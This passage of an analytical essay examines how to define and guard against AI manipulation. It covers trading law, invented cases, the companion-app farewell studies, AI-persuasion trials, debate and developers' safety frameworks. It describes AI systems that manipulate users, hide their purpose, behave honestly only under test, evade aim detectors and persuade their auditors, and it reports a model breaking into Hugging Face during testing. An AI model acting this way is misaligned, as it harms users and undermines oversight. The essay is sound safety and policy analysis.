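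| Negligence or a duty to test | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

A court could also impute intent to the firm, for instance by treating the program's aim as an employee's. The firm would then be liable in all three cases, but only if someone could show that the program had that aim. They might do this by changing how other traders respond and seeing whether the program adapts.

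Strict liability removes the need to prove intent or carelessness, but it doesn't distinguish manipulative orders from legitimate ones. If the law dropped "with the intent to cancel" from its definition of spoofing, every bid and offer would be illegal. It would need another test, such as the EU's test of whether an order gives misleading signals, and could then punish firms whose honest orders happened to mislead.

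A duty to test seems the most practical addition for learning algorithms. Mizuta proposes obliging builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets, and the experiment suggests that a useful test needs a simulated market that reacts to the program's trades. A firm that tested only on historical prices would not see how its program moves the market.

### From trading to conversation

The spoofing rule is easier to apply than a ban on bad motives because it concerns one concrete intention. The bank could adopt a similar rule against announcing a deadline that it intends to extend. Records showing that it had extended 990 of its last 1,000 deadlines would be evidence of that intention, much like the fill rates in Coscia's case. An instruction to the assistant to "create urgency" would be comparable to the request for a decoy.

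The EU's separation of civil and criminal rules could also apply to AI. A regulator could order the bank to correct a misleading assistant without showing that anyone meant to mislead, and reserve criminal charges for managers who did.

Backtesting would protect the bank's customers less well than it protects a market, because old sales conversations include customers' reactions to pressure, while historical prices don't include the effects of a new program's trades. An assistant trained on those conversations could learn that false deadlines lead to sales before it ever talked to a customer. To check for this, the bank would need simulated customers that respond to pressure, which are harder to build than simulated traders.

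The bank also shouldn't copy trading law's tolerance of silence. Traders can usually keep what they know to themselves, and the CFTC says their silence isn't deceptive unless they already have a duty to disclose. It treats some half-truths as fraud, which might cover an assistant that describes only the washing machines that broke down. But a customer who asks the assistant for advice expects more help than anonymous traders owe each other.

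*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies a learning program that trades in a simulated market and can write social media posts. It warns that such programs may learn to promote a stock to profit when its price rises. Investigators could compare the posts with the program's trades and the stock's price, as they would for a human promoter.

Most conversations give investigators much less to compare than trading does. An exchange records when each order arrived, how long it lasted and whether anyone accepted it, so investigators can compare one trader's figures with everyone else's. Even then, the CFTC acknowledges that showing a price was artificial sometimes takes economic analysis. The bank can save every word its assistant writes, but it has no similar record of what customers believed before and after each remark, and no benchmark like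 a market price for judging whether a decision about a warranty was sound.

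## Cases where the criteria disagree

Judging the same conversation by each of the four targets could lead to different verdicts, even with complete records of what people believed, what training rewarded and why a system chose its words. Eight cases show where the verdicts differ. The first seven are invented, so their facts are not in dispute, and the eighth is a real practice of companion apps.

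1. **Tutor.** A developer rewards a mathematics tutor for students' test scores. It explains fractions clearly, and the students give up some mistaken beliefs.
2. **Guilt trip.** A user tells a chatbot that she won't lend her brother €500. The chatbot, which its developer trained only to predict text, replies, "After everything he's done for you?" She lends him the money and never gets it back.
3. **Medicine.** A patient keeps putting off a medicine he needs. A health assistant that earns reward when patients take their medicine tells him, falsely, that his prescription runs out tonight. He takes it and recovers.
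4. **Mistaken advice.** An assistant that earns reward for agreeing with a panel of analysts recommends the fund it judges best for a customer. The analysts were wrong, and she loses €2,000.
5. **Plane crashes.** A railway's travel assistant, which earns reward for selling tickets, tells a customer about several real, recent plane crashes. She cancels a two-hour flight and spends eleven miserable hours on trains.
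6. **Failed attempt.** The bank's assistant, still trained on sales, invents a deadline to sell a warranty, and the customer ignores it.
7. **Smoking warning.** A health service's system earns reward when smokers quit. It shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung. He already knew the risks, but the picture upsets him and he quits.
8. **Companion.** A user says goodbye to a companion app, and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

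We assume that in cases 3, 5 and 6 the assistant chose its words for their effect on the person. The verdicts still depend on how one defines each criterion, so the next table gives a narrow and a broad reading of each.

| Criterion | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The person ended up worse off | Also covers messages that were likely to do harm or that impaired the person's reasoning |
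| Incentive | Training rewarded influencing people this way | Training reinforced the behavior for any reason |
| Aim | The system sought a belief it took to be false, or sought to prevent reflection | The system sought to change what the person believed or did |
| Means | The message uses a false deadline, guilt or pleading | The message uses anything except accurate, representative evidence and sound argument |

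In the table of verdicts, "yes" means that both readings flag the case and "broad" that only the broad one does.

| Case | Effect | Incentive | Aim | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | No | Yes | Broad | No |
| Guilt trip | Yes | Broad | No | Yes |
| Medicine | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken advice | Yes | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Plane crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad |
| Failed attempt | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
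| Smoking warning | No | Yes | Broad | Broad |
| Companion | Broad | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

### A lie that helps the patient

An effects rule based only on the patient's health permits the false deadline, because he would have been worse off without it. But hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In its example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be doing the right thing on balance, but it would still have been better to find an honest way.

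On Massimo Renzo's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, something is still wrong in such cases because manipulators can get people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The patient takes the medicine because of a deadline that doesn't exist, when his reason should be that he is ill.

The EU's AI Act would probably allow both the lie and a false deadline that leads to a good purchase. Lawyers disagree about whether it would still allow a well-meant trick that causes harm, for example because the medicine reacts badly with another one. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring, for some techniques, that the provider or deployer intended significant harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* warns that some of the bans can apply regardless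 of the company's intent, which is closer to the Commission's own statement that intent is not necessary.

### True stories and false advice

Most people would call the railway assistant's stories about plane crashes manipulative, but not the other assistant's mistaken fund recommendation. The crash stories, adapted from an example by Carroll and colleagues, are all true, so a rule that checked only whether each statement was accurate would get both cases wrong.

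Philosophers who think of manipulation as trickery disagree about a similar point. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad, while others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting belief or reason is objectively faulty. The mistaken adviser did not manipulate on Mills's view, because it believed in the fund, but on Hanna's view it needs some further defense, such as having given its reasons openly.

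Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal persuasion prohibit appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept, which suggests a practical test. A tester could ask the railway's model how dangerous flying is in a separate conversation, where it has no ticket to sell. If it answers that flying is very safe, it has been giving the customer a reason it doesn't accept. The financial assistant would pass, because it would recommend the same fund in both conversations. The test would miss a model that had learned the railway's exaggeration during training and repeated it in every conversation.

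The smoking warning shows why the broad reading of means goes too far. Under that reading, the photograph counts as manipulative because the smoker learns nothing new from it. But the encyclopedia notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they add no information. It makes a similar point about using the Golden Rule to get people to imagine how an action would feel to someone else.

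A middle reading would allow emotional appeals that are in proportion to the facts. It allows the photograph if the disease is common enough among smokers to justify the alarm, and flags the crash stories because crashes are too rare to justify the fear. This improves on the narrow reading, which allows both, and the broad reading, which flags both. A grader has to know the risks to apply the middle reading, as with the warning about the burst hose.

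### Guilt without a reward

Training gave the second chatbot an incentive to use guilt under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but only because that definition covers behavior that increases the reward "or decreases the loss", meaning the error that training minimizes. A model that predicts text reduces its loss by reproducing guilt trips wherever human writers would have used them.

But that loss depends only on how well the output matches the training text, not on anyone's reaction. In a causal influence diagram, no path would run from the chatbot's words through the user's feelings to the loss, so there is no instrumental control incentive to make her feel guilty. The broad reading covers this case only because it covers nearly everything a model learns, including how to give honest answers, so it is of little use as a test for manipulation.

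The chatbot isn't manipulative by the aim criterion either, so the user has lost €500 and nobody is at fault. The encyclopedia mentions one way to avoid this, which is to call a system manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. As with a duty to test trading programs, an investigator would then look at the developer's precautions, such as what it filtered out of the training data.

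### Companion apps that plead at goodbye

The eighth case comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), who first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. Apps therefore often have a chance to respond to a goodbye before the user leaves.

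The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. Emotional manipulation appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. In total, 374 of the 1,000 replies from these five apps were manipulative. None of the replies were manipulative from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation.

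One experiment measured the effect on 1,161 adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
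|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The first manipulative reply in the table worked through curiosity, and anger helped to explain why people kept writing after each of the five. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

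The effect criterion is hard to apply to these results. Pleading kept people an average of 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply did, which hardly counts as damage. If that happened every evening, it would add up to about 2.6 hours a year, but nobody in the study used the app repeatedly. The broad reading has a better case, since most of the people who wrote back were doing something they had just said they didn't want to do.

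How the apps fare on the incentive and aim criteria is still unknown. Most of these companies earn more when people stay longer, and Flourish's clean record is consistent with a commercial explanation, but Flourish may differ from the other apps in many ways. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the pleading comes from optimizing the model, from developers' prompts or from an unplanned effect of fine-tuning. A tester could get some evidence about the aim by having simulated users say that the app will close in five seconds whatever it replies. If the app pleads with these users as often as with others, it is probably following a habit rather than trying to keep them, unless it doesn't take the deadline into account.

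Only the means criterion gives a clear verdict, and even that needs an exception. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, but a user may have picked a possessive character on purpose. According to the encyclopedia, playing on people's emotions in a drama needn't be wrong.

The table also suggests that a developer who rewarded both long sessions and loyal users in training would have reason to drop the pleading, which puts people off, and keep the curiosity hook, which held people longest without making them more inclined to quit. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, curiosity holds people less easily when they perceive manipulative intent. A system trained this way would therefore do better if its purpose stayed hidden.

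### Typical errors and who pays for them

A rule that targets effects typically goes wrong by flagging honest advice that turns out badly. This hurts the developer first, but it also hurts customers if assistants become too cautious to recommend anything. The rule also misses deception that happens to do no damage. The person who was deceived still has a grievance, and the same deception may harm the next person.

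Incentive rules flag services whose purpose is to change people's minds. If the developer removes the reward for doing so, students lose a good tutor and smokers lose a warning that might have saved their lives. These rules typically miss manipulation that a model copied from text or that someone requested in its instructions. Such manipulation harms users, even though the developer may sincerely believe the system is safe.

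Under the narrow reading of aims, most false positives come from poor evidence, such as a probe that misclassifies ordinary sales talk as deceit, and they harm honest developers. The broad reading would also wrongly flag every teacher. The typical false negative is harm caused by carelessness or by an aim that nobody can prove, where the company keeps the sale even though the customer has lost money.

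A list of banned tactics will sometimes block a blunt warning that someone needed, and that person may never know what they missed. It also fails to stop new tactics and misleading selections of true facts. Those failures do the most harm to people whom a system has learned to recognize as easy to influence.

### Combining the criteria

Combining the criteria might reduce these errors, but comparing the combinations requires deciding which of the eight cases a safeguard should catch. This comparison assumes it should clear the tutor, the mistaken advice and the smoking warning, and catch the other five. The medicine case is the most debatable of the five. The table uses the narrow readings and treats an unknown verdict as "no".

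| Rule | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Mistaken advice | Medicine, failed attempt, companion |
| Incentive | Tutor, smoking warning | Guilt trip, companion |
| Aim | None | Guilt trip, companion |
| Means | None | Plane crashes |
| Any of the four | Tutor, mistaken advice, smoking warning | None |
| All four | None | All five |
| At least two | None | Companion |
| Effect and means | None | Medicine, plane crashes, failed attempt, companion |
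| Aim or means | None | None |

Flagging any case that meets at least one criterion catches all five, but it also flags teaching, health warnings and honest mistakes. Requiring all four criteria flags nothing. This rule clears the guilt trip because the chatbot had no aim, and the failed attempt because the customer lost nothing. The result is even odder with the broad readings, where the same rule flags the mistaken adviser, who meets all four criteria, but still clears the guilt trip.

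Philosophers have had a similar problem defining manipulation. Joel Rudinow defines it as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, while Patricia Greenspan thinks it contains elements of both deception and coercion. The encyclopedia objects to Greenspan's view because some manipulation is only pressure and some is only trickery. A definition with "or" covers both kinds but doesn't explain what they have in common, an omission that matters more for a theory than for a safeguard.

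The perfect score for "aim or means" deserves some suspicion. It rests on only eight cases, and the rule depends on knowing the system's aims, which the invented cases stipulate. Without that knowledge, the rule misses the crash stories unless the list of means also covers misleading selection. The "at least two" rule misses the companion app only because outsiders can't see how the company trained it. An investigator with access to the training records might find the second "yes" that the rule needs.

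### Bans, training penalties and release tests

Which combination is best also depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a case really is manipulation, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, pM, exceeds the expected cost of flagging, (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

The probability p has to exceed 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, but only 0.05 if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

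A legal ban belongs near the first of these figures, because a wrong verdict can bring a large fine and drive useful products off the market. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by requiring both a forbidden technique and likely harm, as the AI Act does. But the Act's threshold of significant harm is so high that its ban probably wouldn't cover any of the eight cases as described. Lawmakers could instead ban a narrow kind of conduct that has few honest uses, without requiring proof of harm.

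American states have taken the second route with companion apps. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that most of the twelve laws require "reasonable measures" to protect minors from certain outputs. Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546*, one of the most specific, requires operators to take such measures when a minor wants to leave, to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. For reward schemes, which have more innocent uses, the same law's test is whether their purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize the time spent with the app. Effects matter again in lawsuits, where users who suffer an injury can claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting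 Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

Oregon's rule covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" but probably not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which kept people chatting more than twice as long. The House version of Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), might also cover the second message, because its examples include statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". But a court would then have to decide what a developer designed a statement to do. New York's law, signed on October 28, 2026, restricts simulated emotions in general for users under 18, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), so it could remove harmless warmth as well as pleading.

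In training, one wrongly penalized reply does almost no harm, but a consistent error teaches the model a habit, such as never warning customers about burst hoses. Both kinds of error then recur in millions of conversations, so neither deserves much more weight than the other. It seems most suitable to penalize listed tactics and the use of facts or emotions out of proportion to the evidence. With good risk data, this penalty would catch the same five cases and clear the other three. Adding a detector for bad aims would risk teaching the model to evade it. The developer can also remove incentives that the job doesn't need, such as the bank's sales reward, and leave the tutor's in place.

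Before release, a false alarm may take up only some of a reviewer's time, so it is reasonable to flag a system that meets any one of the criteria. Connecticut's law gives companies a reason to check carefully. Tobey and colleagues explain that the law forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

The work is manageable because an incentive belongs to the whole training setup, so a reviewer can examine it once instead of in every conversation. With the tutor flagged, testers would know to check whether it ever frightens students into memorizing answers. For a companion app, they could simulate farewells as De Freitas and colleagues did. Even at Chai's 13.5% rate of manipulative replies, the lowest of the five, 20 farewells would give them about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

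## Which target would work for AI that persuades better than any human

A reviewer can expose a companion app with twenty simulated farewells only because the reviewer can recognize when the app pleads with users to stay. A much more persuasive system might keep people talking in ways no reviewer would recognize, or convince the reviewer that nothing is wrong. This would make effects, incentives and intentions all harder to use as targets, but for different reasons.

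### AI against paid human persuaders

In short text conversations, AI already persuades better than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

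| Human persuaders | Change they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. No individual debater, online worker or tournament winner had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

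In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

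Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Beyond a short text conversation

Winning a 14-minute chat is only a small part of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, also counts building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what people think others believe, and founding movements as persuasion. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman" for a system that is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects, for example by being a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. By this broad standard, Linch places current systems between a median person and a median professional.

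The main reason to doubt AI's influence in the real world is that people have found so little of it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks at the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90% of that. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points, the targeted voters would have shifted by an average of about 0.2 points. Tadepalli adds that none of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience.

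The low reply rate is better evidence than the election result, which had many causes. But the low rate matters less for apps that people already open every day. Some evidence of success also comes from outside the laboratory. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts outperformed about 98% of real users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counselor. The deception was unethical, but a manipulative system wouldn't be bound by research ethics either.

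AI is superhuman at one narrow kind of persuasion, but nobody has shown that it is superhuman at other kinds. A safeguard chosen now may still have to work if AI becomes superhuman at those too.

### Effects when the judges have been persuaded

Measuring harm by asking the people affected means relying on the judgment of people the system may have persuaded. Hackenburg's participants were already poor judges of honesty. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A more persuasive assistant could leave the bank's customers worse off but more satisfied.

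Supporters of an effects target can reply that they don't need to ask the customers, because they can use questions with fixed answers, such as how often a washing machine breaks down. An assistant that changes what a customer believes about the machine still can't change the repair records. The bank could also check a random 5% of the factual advice its assistant gives. If the assistant misled customers 100 times and couldn't tell which advice the bank would check, it would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping every check.

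A capable system may be able to tell which questions can be checked. It could be strictly accurate about breakdown rates but misleading about whether a customer should trust the bank or whether the government should regulate AI. Good results on checkable questions would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on the others, where the most important persuasion may take place.

Comparing a system's users with people who never use it can show how far the users' opinions have moved, even on questions with no right answer. But opinions spread. If the system shifts its users' opinions by 10 points and 60% of that shift reaches the comparison group through friends and news, a trial will show a difference of only 4 points. If the system influences what everyone reads, the trial may show no difference. Researchers would therefore need to record opinions before a system comes into wide use and choose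 comparison groups that have little contact with its users.

Someone still has to decide whether the change was bad. That person should also not have used the system, and should see the product records and the customer's decision but not the assistant's arguments for it. This is practical for the bank, but on a disputed political question it only moves the decision to people influenced by other sources.

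### Incentives and greater ability

Removing the incentive to manipulate has the advantage that nobody has to out-argue the system, however persuasive it is. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about causal influence diagrams applies better to a very capable system than to a weak one, because it describes policies that are optimal for the reward, and a more capable system is likely to come closer to such a policy.

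Where some incentive remains, however, greater ability can make it matter for the first time. Suppose a manipulative remark raises a customer's rating by 2 points when it works and lowers it by 1 when the customer notices. If it works with probability p, the average change is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

An assistant that succeeds at manipulation 20% of the time loses 0.4 points per attempt on average, so training teaches it to stop. Under the same reward scheme, one that succeeds 60% of the time gains 0.8 points per attempt, so training teaches it to continue. A developer who saw no manipulation in last year's model therefore can't assume that the same training is safe for this year's.

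Removing the incentive completely is difficult because a useful assistant has to please someone. The bank could replace customers' ratings with records of repairs and fees, but its managers would still choose which version to keep, and a persuasive assistant could influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might persuade the people responsible for auditing them. MONA, the training method in which an overseer approves each step, has the same problem because a single persuasive message could win approval for a step that doesn't deserve it.

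The overseer could judge the proposed action from independent data, without reading the system's case for it. The overseer would then sometimes reject good ideas that only the system could explain. That loss seems acceptable when the system is selling savings funds, where the relevant data exist, but large in scientific research.

More persuasive systems also have larger side effects. A system with no incentive to change political opinions may still change them by answering questions unusually convincingly. Farquhar and colleagues hope that political beliefs are fairly stable, but they base this hope on people's experience of ordinary influence.

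### Aims that nobody can verify

Knowing a system's aims would protect best against tactics that nobody has thought of. An assistant whose only aim is for customers to understand their options has no reason to use a new manipulative tactic, even one that a tester couldn't recognize.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become harder as models do more reasoning without writing it down. If the system is very persuasive, the reasoning it does write may also be an argument aimed at the person who reads it. Probes have an advantage here because they measure the model's internal activity and don't rely on its explanation. But people have to label the examples used to train probes, and those who can't recognize a sophisticated manipulation will label it as honest.

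Behavioral tests avoid some of this, because a tester doesn't need to understand why an assistant's arguments work to check whether it stops promoting a fund once the customer has bought it. But a system that recognizes the test could behave honestly until it ended, so a clean result is weaker evidence for such a system, even though the result matters more. Aims would be the best target if anyone could read them reliably. That is a reason to research how to read them, but developers can't yet rely on such readings to approve a release.

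### Choosing among sound arguments

A rule about means can require every argument to be accurate and still leave the system free to choose among accurate arguments. Suppose the bank's assistant can write 1,000 replies to a customer that all pass the bank's checks. Their effects on the chance of a purchase average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The most effective reply would typically raise the chance of a purchase by 3.24 standard deviations, or about 6.5 points.

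The assistant has to predict which reply that is. If its predictions correlate with the real effects at ρ, choosing the reply it rates highest adds about 6.5ρ points. A weak model with ρ = 0.1 gains 0.65 points, and a strong one with ρ = 0.9 gains 5.8. The stronger model gets nine times the influence from the same set of permitted replies, and could use it in either direction.

A system can also decide which facts come to light. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts this as a form of persuasion, and the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow modeled it in 2011. Suppose a risky fund suits 30 customers in 100. If they buy it, those 30 each gain €1,000 and the other 70 each lose €1,000. A customer buys if she thinks the fund has at least a 50% chance of suiting her. The assistant designs a questionnaire that returns "suitable" for all 30 customers the fund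 suits and for 30 of the other 70.

A customer whose result is "suitable" now has a 50% chance that the fund suits her, so 60 customers buy it, compared with 30 after an accurate questionnaire. The assistant can report every result truthfully and explain exactly how the questionnaire works. Customers' beliefs become more accurate, with their average Brier loss falling from 0.21 to 0.15. On average, customers neither gain nor lose money, but 30 of them lose €1,000 each. The counterfactual measure of harm would count those losses, which don't show up in an average.

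Controlling how the system chooses what to say would remedy both problems. An independent body could design the questionnaire, and the bank could select replies for accuracy and clarity without predicting what the customer will buy. In the earlier example, this would remove the gain from predicting effects. But inspectors would have to examine how the company trains the assistant and selects its replies, because no single reply would reveal a violation. A rule about means would then need much of the same evidence as a rule about incentives.

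### Debate before a human judge

When an AI system presents only some of the facts, a second system can supply the ones it left out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge could reach the right answer on questions too difficult to check alone. In the bank's case, an assistant that described only three repair reports would face an opponent with a reason to mention the other seven.

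Debate has worked fairly well on questions with known answers. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive without further training, for instance by having them write several arguments and use the most convincing one, also helped judges find the truth. This suggests that persuasive ability need not be harmful when both sides have it.

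The benefit was smaller on controversial topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4–10% over talking to a single AI adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs gained the most.

A more capable debater could also build an argument so complicated that its honest opponent can't find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to deal with this. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are. The proof doesn't show that a human judge will follow the debate correctly.

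Debate also works only if the debaters are about equally able and really oppose each other. Two copies of the same model might share a bias or leave out the same facts. Hackenburg's participants responded more to the number of claims than to their accuracy, so a judge might favor whichever side made more claims. Giving both sides a strict word limit and the judge time to check sources would reduce this risk. The bank could use debates to audit a sample of conversations, since staging one over every €100 warranty would be excessive.

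### Limits on length, personalization and contact

Hackenburg's results suggest that making AI write less and more slowly could be a simpler safeguard. This was the only change in the experiments that removed AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but it also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points. Such a limit would suit a chatbot that canvasses voters better than one that explains a medical diagnosis, where people need the detail. It also might not sufficiently reduce the persuasiveness of a future system that could choose the most effective 50 words.

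The evidence for limiting personalization is weaker because, as Simon notes, personalization has added little to political persuasion. But a model can recognize a few gullible users and treat them differently, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did, without changing the average effect much. Withholding information about traits like gullibility from the model could prevent this, though it would also stop the model from adapting its advice to people who need special care.

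Limits on contact address a different risk, which comes from repeated conversations. The effect of one conversation on opinions mostly fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations sustain or compound it. Gausen reports that in the AI Security Institute's research on companionship, people became most attached to AI that was moderately relationship-seeking. A rule that banned only the clingiest behavior could therefore miss the AI people find hardest to leave. A daily time limit would cover both kinds of AI but would also cut off lonely people who benefit from the conversation.

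### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

Some AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" and presented its trials with human participants as a way to measure the risk.

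Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation, under misuse. Its misalignment section has separate levels for stealth, awareness of the model's own situation, and machine-learning research. The manipulation threshold therefore covers someone who uses a model to manipulate people, but doesn't clearly cover a model that manipulates without being asked. Trials could still help with both, since they measure how much influence a model can have. A developer can use the results to decide when stronger safeguards are necessary, but not whether those safeguards should target effects, incentives or intentions.

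OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2023, its first framework listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, though its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company handles persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

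OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a high bar for severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion also fits the last criterion badly, because opinions usually change slowly and people can change them back. But this reasoning is weakest for the most persuasive systems, because the people they convince might see nothing to remedy.

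Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even among the risks that OpenAI had set aside for further research. One safety researcher defended the decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), partly on the grounds that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That argument is weaker now that Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute have both measured persuasion in large trials. But the trials are slow. Hackenburg's four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and many models are replaced by a newer version in less time than that.

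In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to hacking risks. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Persuasion remains outside the framework unless the new version restores it as a category.

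The new monitoring that OpenAI announced at the same time could still become relevant, because a validated detector for manipulation could run on it during training, before customers use the model. The system applies classifiers to a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.
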